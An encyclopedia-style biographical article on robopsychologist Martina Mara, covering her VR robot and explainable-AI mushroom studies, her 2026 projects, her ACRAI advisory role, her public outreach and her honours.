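Physical robots make such studies expensive, and much of what CoBot Studio found about signals came from VR. Mara, Winklbauer, Siedl and Leichtmann therefore tested whether a virtual robot gives the same results as a physical one. JKU lists their paper, *Can VR Robots Stand in for the Real Thing?*, which appeared in March 2026 and won a conference award. They compared 61 people who had played the collaboration game with the physical cobot and 39 who had played it with a virtual twin. The game, procedure and robot's behaviour were the same for both groups, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

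| Measure | Physical robot compared with virtual twin |
|---|---|
| Self-reports, including attitudes and trust | No significant difference |
| Time needed for the tasks | Longer with the physical robot |
| Effects of the two tutorials | Only partly the same |
| Cost of the study | Substantially higher with the physical robot |

Lindinger had preferred drones to simulations because people could feel that the drones were there. Physical presence made no detectable difference in the self-reports, although 39 and 61 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Researchers outside Linz had a similar result a few months later in *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), where participants perceived the way a robot moved around people similarly in VR and in reality.

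The tutorial result matters more for Mara's kind of research, because an experimenter usually wants to know whether changing something, such as a signal, changes how people react. If such an effect appears only partly in the other setting, similar average ratings offer little reassurance. In their 2023 guidelines, Mara and colleagues had suggested that researchers could test the effects of different robot signals relatively easily in VR. The advantage of movement over light comes from a VR study, so it still needs a test with a physical robot.

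### Explanations for mushroom hunters

Similarly, people who rely on an AI system's advice need to know why it recommends something so that they can judge whether to follow it. Mara's laboratory and JKU's Visual Data Science Lab studied this with a game in which an app classifies mushrooms from photographs and the player decides whether to pick them. Mushrooms suit this purpose because a mistake with a real one can be fatal.

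Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues first ran the game online with 410 people, as reported in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (2023). Some participants saw each recommendation explained with a picture marking the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI and with examples for comparison. Independently of this, some received general information about how the AI worked. The explanations led to better decisions and more appropriate levels of trust. Neither the general information nor knowing more about mushrooms or AI improved decisions.

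The two treatments closely match the two proposals in Mara's inaugural lecture, and only the one in which the machine explained itself did better. The long cobot tutorial had been similarly disappointing. A few paragraphs in an online experiment are a weak test of public education, which may have other benefits, such as helping people decide whether to use a system. But the evidence from Linz favours giving people an explanation with the recommendation when they have to make an immediate decision.

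The team then moved the game into an artificial indoor forest at a media art festival. The artist Birke van Maartens designed the forest, and Lindinger, Mara's former colleague at the Futurelab, helped conceive the game. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports on 328 visitors who walked through the forest with a tablet. Half of the design was the same as before, with one group seeing only the AI's recommendations and the other also seeing explanations. Visitors with explanations again judged more accurately which mushrooms were edible and made better decisions about picking them.

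This time the explanations had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. That is not necessarily a failure, because a good explanation should make people trust the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and these two changes can cancel out in an average rating. People's decisions are the better measure, and they improved in both settings.

A further experiment with 501 participants, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared three kinds of explanation. Showing people the most similar example images generally helped them most. The game has since become an exhibit at Ars Electronica, where visitors scan mushroom objects among the plants, see a photograph of a mushroom and decide whether it is poisonous.

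### Projects from 2026

The lab's newer projects are about AI at work and in public life as well as robots. Five of them started in 2026, according to the project lists of JKU and the lab's own page at Johannes Kepler University Linz:

| Project | Subject | Period | Funder | Mara's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPLIFT_AI | How employees in Upper Austria see AI, and how to improve their AI skills | February 2026 – July 2028 | Other sponsors | Leader |
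| ExplAIn Together | Citizen science on AI explanations | March 2026 – February 2028 | Austrian Science Fund (FWF) | Leader |
| StratP A.S CONTINUING | Robots that learn to grasp when several choices make sense | April 2026 – March 2027 | FFG | Researcher |
| StratP NEXT | Sensing and modelling in production | May 2026 – March 2029 | Other sponsors | Researcher |
| UXUIAI | AI in user experience and interaction | May 2026 – March 2029 | FFG | None listed |

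Mara also leads an FFG project on explaining AI in immersive environments, which runs from July 2025 to August 2027. ExplAIn Together is the closest successor to the mushroom experiments, but this time members of the public are to take part in the research on explanations. The grasping project is again about robot arms. Its robot has more than one sensible option, which would also make its next move harder for a person beside it to predict.

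## Advisory posts, public communication and honours

Mara was advising the Austrian government on robots before she became a professor. In August 2017, at the European Forum Alpbach, the ministry of transport, innovation and technology presented a "robot council" that included Mara, who was still at the Futurelab. The council formally established itself on 24 October as the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI). It had no decision-making power. Its task was to identify the opportunities and risks of robots and AI and make recommendations to the minister, which it also published.

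### ACRAI and its white paper

The other members came from fields such as law, philosophy and automation, and employees and industry each had a representative. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, chaired the council. The ministry's fact sheet *Akzeptanz von Robotern* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Innovation und Technologie, 2017) introduces the members and reports a survey of 1,000 people in Austria. Sixty-one per cent were enthusiastic or confident about robots in everyday life, but only 36 per cent of working respondents felt that way about robots at work. Two-thirds thought Austria needed a comprehensive strategy for robots.

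In November 2018 the council published its first written statement, the white paper *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (2018), or "Shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and artificial intelligence". Its main recommendations were to:

- develop the national strategy in small steps and keep revising it, because the technology was changing too fast for a single long-term plan;
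- involve citizens as well as experts and interest groups;
- put public money into research, infrastructure and retraining, and concentrate on niches where a small country can compete;
- try out high-risk applications in "sandboxes" and "testbeds", where developers, companies and politicians can learn from them under controlled conditions;
- review the law together with the European Union, and develop tools for certifying and auditing AI systems.

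The council also wanted AI systems to make their decisions understandable to the people affected, as far as this was technically possible. It held that machines neither can nor should bear moral responsibility, which therefore stays with people. But it did not want developers to take this as permission to omit safeguards, and recommended designing mechanisms for ethical behaviour into machines.

The council's nine members, including Köszegi, Scheutz and Mara, edited the white paper together. No chapter has a named author, so it is uncertain which parts Mara wrote, but the chapter on society is close to her research. It warns that people may lose their sense of control, become attached to machines that cannot return the attachment, or feel less capable when a machine takes over something they were good at. It also suggests that a "social robot" is any robot that people without special training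 have to deal with, which would include the self-driving cars she had studied at the Futurelab.

The same chapter cites an article by Mara and Appel, among others, for the claim that very humanlike robots often repel people. But four years later, Mara's own meta-analysis could neither confirm nor reject the drop in Mori's curve.

The white paper's influence on policy is hard to trace. Austria has since adopted a national AI strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030, but the research council FORWIT and a newer advisory board on AI have called for a complete overhaul. If the government had kept revising its strategy as ACRAI recommended, such an overhaul might not have been necessary.

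Mara no longer belongs to ACRAI. The biographical note in *Martina Mara* refers in the past tense to her many years of activity there. An Ars Electronica biography from around October 2022 still called her a member, but it mentions no honour after 2018 and may have been out of date.

### Two boards, a jury and an initiative

Mara's biographical note, written in 2021 or later, lists her as a member of the supervisory board of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), the national funding body for industry-related research and development, which funded CoBot Studio. It is unclear whether she is still a member. A list of the board on the FFG's website does not include her, but it uses a ministry's former name, so it is too old to settle the question. In 2025 a lack of money led the FFG to turn down 34 per cent of the projects it considered eligible, about 760 projects worth some €430 million.

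Mara is no longer on the board of the Ludwig Boltzmann Society, which runs research institutes outside the universities. In 2025 it had 15, in medicine and the life sciences and in the humanities, social sciences and cultural studies. The board is the society's highest governing body and has eleven unpaid members. The science minister appoints six, and the society's members elect the other five. Mara was on the board when she spoke to Fronius in 2019. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft's *Corporate Governance Bericht* (2026) lists everyone who served in 2025 and does not include her. Five of the current members joined on 30 September 2020, so she may have left then.

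In 2020 Mara also sat on the jury of the Hedy Lamarr Prize, a €10,000 award that the City of Vienna has given each year since 2018 to a woman in Austrian IT research. Vitt (2020) reports in *Laura Nenzi Wins the 2020 Hedy Lamarr Award* that the five jurors had a shortlist of eight and chose Nenzi, who uses logic and mathematics to predict and explain how complex systems behave. Each winner joins the jury, but Mara served as an outside expert. Whether she served in other years is not documented.

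She also co-founded the Initiative Digitalisierung Chancengerecht (IDC), whose name means roughly "equal opportunities in digitalisation". She often takes up this cause in interviews. She told Eva Reisinger of zeit.de that most developers are white men, and that people of colour, people with disabilities and older people have far too little say in products they are also supposed to use. In her lectures she often shows a soap dispenser whose sensor reacts to white hands but not to black ones.

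### A column, an exhibition and songs

Mara returned to newspapers in 2016 with a column in the Oberösterreichische Nachrichten, a regional daily. By March 2017 the column was weekly and covered the social effects of digital media. That month she also appeared in one of seven short films about women in unusual careers, which the public broadcaster ORF showed for International Women's Day. In an interview with Ars Electronica about the campaign, she said she was still often the only woman at the table in discussions of robotics. She said a few television spots would not change that, but that her part would have been worthwhile if they reached even a handful of schoolgirls who thought a technical career was not for them.

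The ACRAI white paper had recommended bringing people into direct contact with robots and AI, because many knew them mainly from science fiction. The exhibition "Me and the Machines" has offered such contact at the Ars Electronica Center since around October 2022, with a changing selection of works chosen by Mara's laboratory. In "Contact", by the artists Emanuel Gollob and Magdalena May, visitors touch an ordinary industrial robot arm and can consider whether it feels like a social counterpart despite looking like a machine.

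Visitors can also take part in studies. In the mushroom game, for example, players get different versions of the AI so that the laboratory can compare what makes people trust it too much. Mara told Ars Electronica that the museum brings her research to schoolchildren, pensioners and artists as well as technology experts.

In 2024 the laboratory turned to music. In April it presented "A Song all about AI" ("A Liadl, ans üwa KI" in dialect) at the Natural History Museum in Vienna. In May it ran a pop-up shop on the main square in Linz with live music, workshops and talks. A September event in Deep Space 8K was billed as presenting what everyone should know about AI through song, rap and Gstanzln, the mocking verses of Austrian folk music.

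The LIT Robopsychology Lab also made a rap about AI's electricity consumption with the musicians Yasmo and Flip, called "Hi, AI (134 TWh)". According to the lab, the number in the title comes from a forecast that AI systems worldwide would soon need up to 134 terawatt hours a year.

### Machines that complement people

Mara's best-known position is that machines should complement people instead of copying them. In March 2017 she said that roboticists think in "far-too-humanoid terms", and asked why a household robot with a feather duster should be more practical than a swarm of small machines that clean floors and walls. Around 2019 she applied the same idea to nursing in her interview with the Volkswagen Foundation. She wanted exoskeletons that support carers' backs when they lift patients and transport robots that fetch the laundry, rather than affectionate androids at the bedside. The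 aim was to give staff more time to talk to people.

In support, she cited a European Commission survey of 27,000 people, who readily accepted robots in space research but hardly at all in caring for children or older people. The 2017 Austrian survey asked about particular tasks, and the answers were more mixed. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents would definitely or probably let a robot steady them while walking, but only 22 per cent would let one operate on them. People do not seem to reject robots in care altogether, and they may accept the kind of physical help that Mara recommends.

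By 2022 she had become more critical of acceptance as a goal. She told Ars Electronica that people like robots with rounded shapes and friendly eyes, but that studies show a cute robot can also more easily get them to reveal personal data or even information about their passwords.

She raised the same concern about voice assistants in the interview with Reisinger, from around 2019. She objected that Siri and Alexa had female voices by default, and compared people's relationship with them to that of master and slave. She thought this revived the cliché of the passive woman who carries out orders. When users asked for sex, Alexa originally replied that it was not "that kind of assistant", which implied that another kind existed. Amazon changed the answers after heavy criticism.

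Mara cited studies in which people perceived female voices as less dominant and more caring, even when the voices came from robots. She acknowledged that there was little long-term research on whether giving orders to Alexa changes how people treat women. As possible remedies, she suggested that developers could use a gender-neutral voice, though some people are uncomfortable when they cannot tell a speaker's gender, or make the assistant sound like a machine. She also advises making robots look like machines. In 2017 she had said that she was for more women in robotics, "not for more female robots".

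### Where the danger lies

When the Volkswagen Foundation asked Mara about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, she advised equal caution about such extreme predictions and about Mark Zuckerberg's belief that AI would solve all of humanity's problems. She argued that people produce the data an algorithm learns from and set the goals it learns to pursue. She therefore saw no need to fear "the system itself", only what individuals did with it and the false assumptions they fed into it.

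Her example was recruitment software at Amazon that had learned from past data to screen out women. She expected "data curators", who check that training data are representative and fair, to become an important profession.

The ACRAI white paper, which Mara had co-edited a year or so earlier, contains an argument against this view. It calls machine-learning algorithms a major potential danger because it is unclear which categories they extract from their data. For example, a neural network trained to recognise traffic signs for self-driving cars may no longer recognise a stop sign once there is a sticker on it. Even if the developers had good intentions and a fair selection of photographs, the network may have learned something other than what they meant to teach it. Part of the risk is then in the system itself, so besides checking the data and the users, someone has to test, or if possible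 prove, how the system will behave.

Mara could rightly reply that people decide whether to let such a car onto the road, which is why the white paper leaves responsibility with people. But this only settles who is to blame for an accident and does not explain what went wrong. Her position is most convincing for software like Amazon's, where the fault can be traced to the data. It is weaker for systems that act on their own in situations their developers did not foresee.

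The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of ACRAI, is closer to Mara on this point. Around the start of 2023 he told Jungnikl-Gossy that the danger comes from people who use AI to sway elections and from corporations that try to steer behaviour, not from robots. He and Mara disagreed about manipulation that people ask for. She said she would happily use an app that manipulated her into doing more sport, and asked what was wrong with influence that an autonomous person had chosen. Coeckelbergh replied that something else may already have influenced the choice.

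Since then her public talks have turned to chatbots. According to JKU, she spoke in October 2025 about the "risks and side effects" of simulated humanity in chatbots, and in February 2026 about the humanisation of AI and trust in information. *Faces of AI*, her article with two colleagues, appeared in the magazine Interactions the same month. Its title recalls her laboratory's earlier analysis of 10,000 media images of AI, in which humanlike and threatening depictions were the most common.

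Judging by the titles of the talks, human likeness is still her subject, but the problem is now that people trust chatbots too easily. Around 2019 she warned that silicone skin and artificial hair frighten people. At that time she also doubted that anyone would truly fall in love with a bot, because bots could not keep up with human humour, creativity and spontaneity. That reasoning is less reassuring now that chatbots are far better at imitating all three.

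The talks are also harder to reconcile with her earlier statement that nobody need fear the system itself, since simulated humanity is part of the system and can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. The two views are still compatible, because companies choose to build chatbots that way and could choose differently.

### Honours

Several of Mara's personal awards are for women, and they recognise her public role at least as much as any particular study. The team awards are for outreach and individual papers. The 2017 road safety prize was also a team award.

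| Year | Award | Awarding body | Category or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | | | |
| 2014 | Talent grant | Province of Upper Austria | Support for talented scientists |
| 2018 | BAWAG Women's Prize | BAWAG, a bank | Not stated |
| 2018 | Futurezone Award | Futurezone, a technology news site | Women in Tech |
| 2019 | Vienna Women's Award | City of Vienna | Digitalisation |
| 2021 | Käthe Leichter Prize | Ministry for digital and economic affairs | Not stated |
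| 2025 | Minerva Award | Not stated | Impact Icon |
| **Team and paper** | | | |
| 2025 | Kepler Award in Science Communications, with four colleagues | JKU | Outreach to the general public |
| 2025 | Honourable mention for a short paper, with two colleagues | Mensch und Computer conference | Probably a paper on chatbots in banking |
| 2026 | Best Paper Award, with three colleagues | Conference on Human-Robot Interaction | Best Theory Paper |

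JKU's *Best Paper Award* (2026) lists Mara, Winklbauer, Siedl and Leichtmann as the recipients of the last prize, at the conference in Edinburgh in March 2026, but does not name the paper. It is almost certainly *Can VR Robots Stand in for the Real Thing?*, which the same four wrote for that conference and which compares a physical cobot with its virtual twin. "Theory" is an unexpected category for an experiment with 100 participants, but the paper's main question, whether researchers can trust results from virtual robots, is about method.
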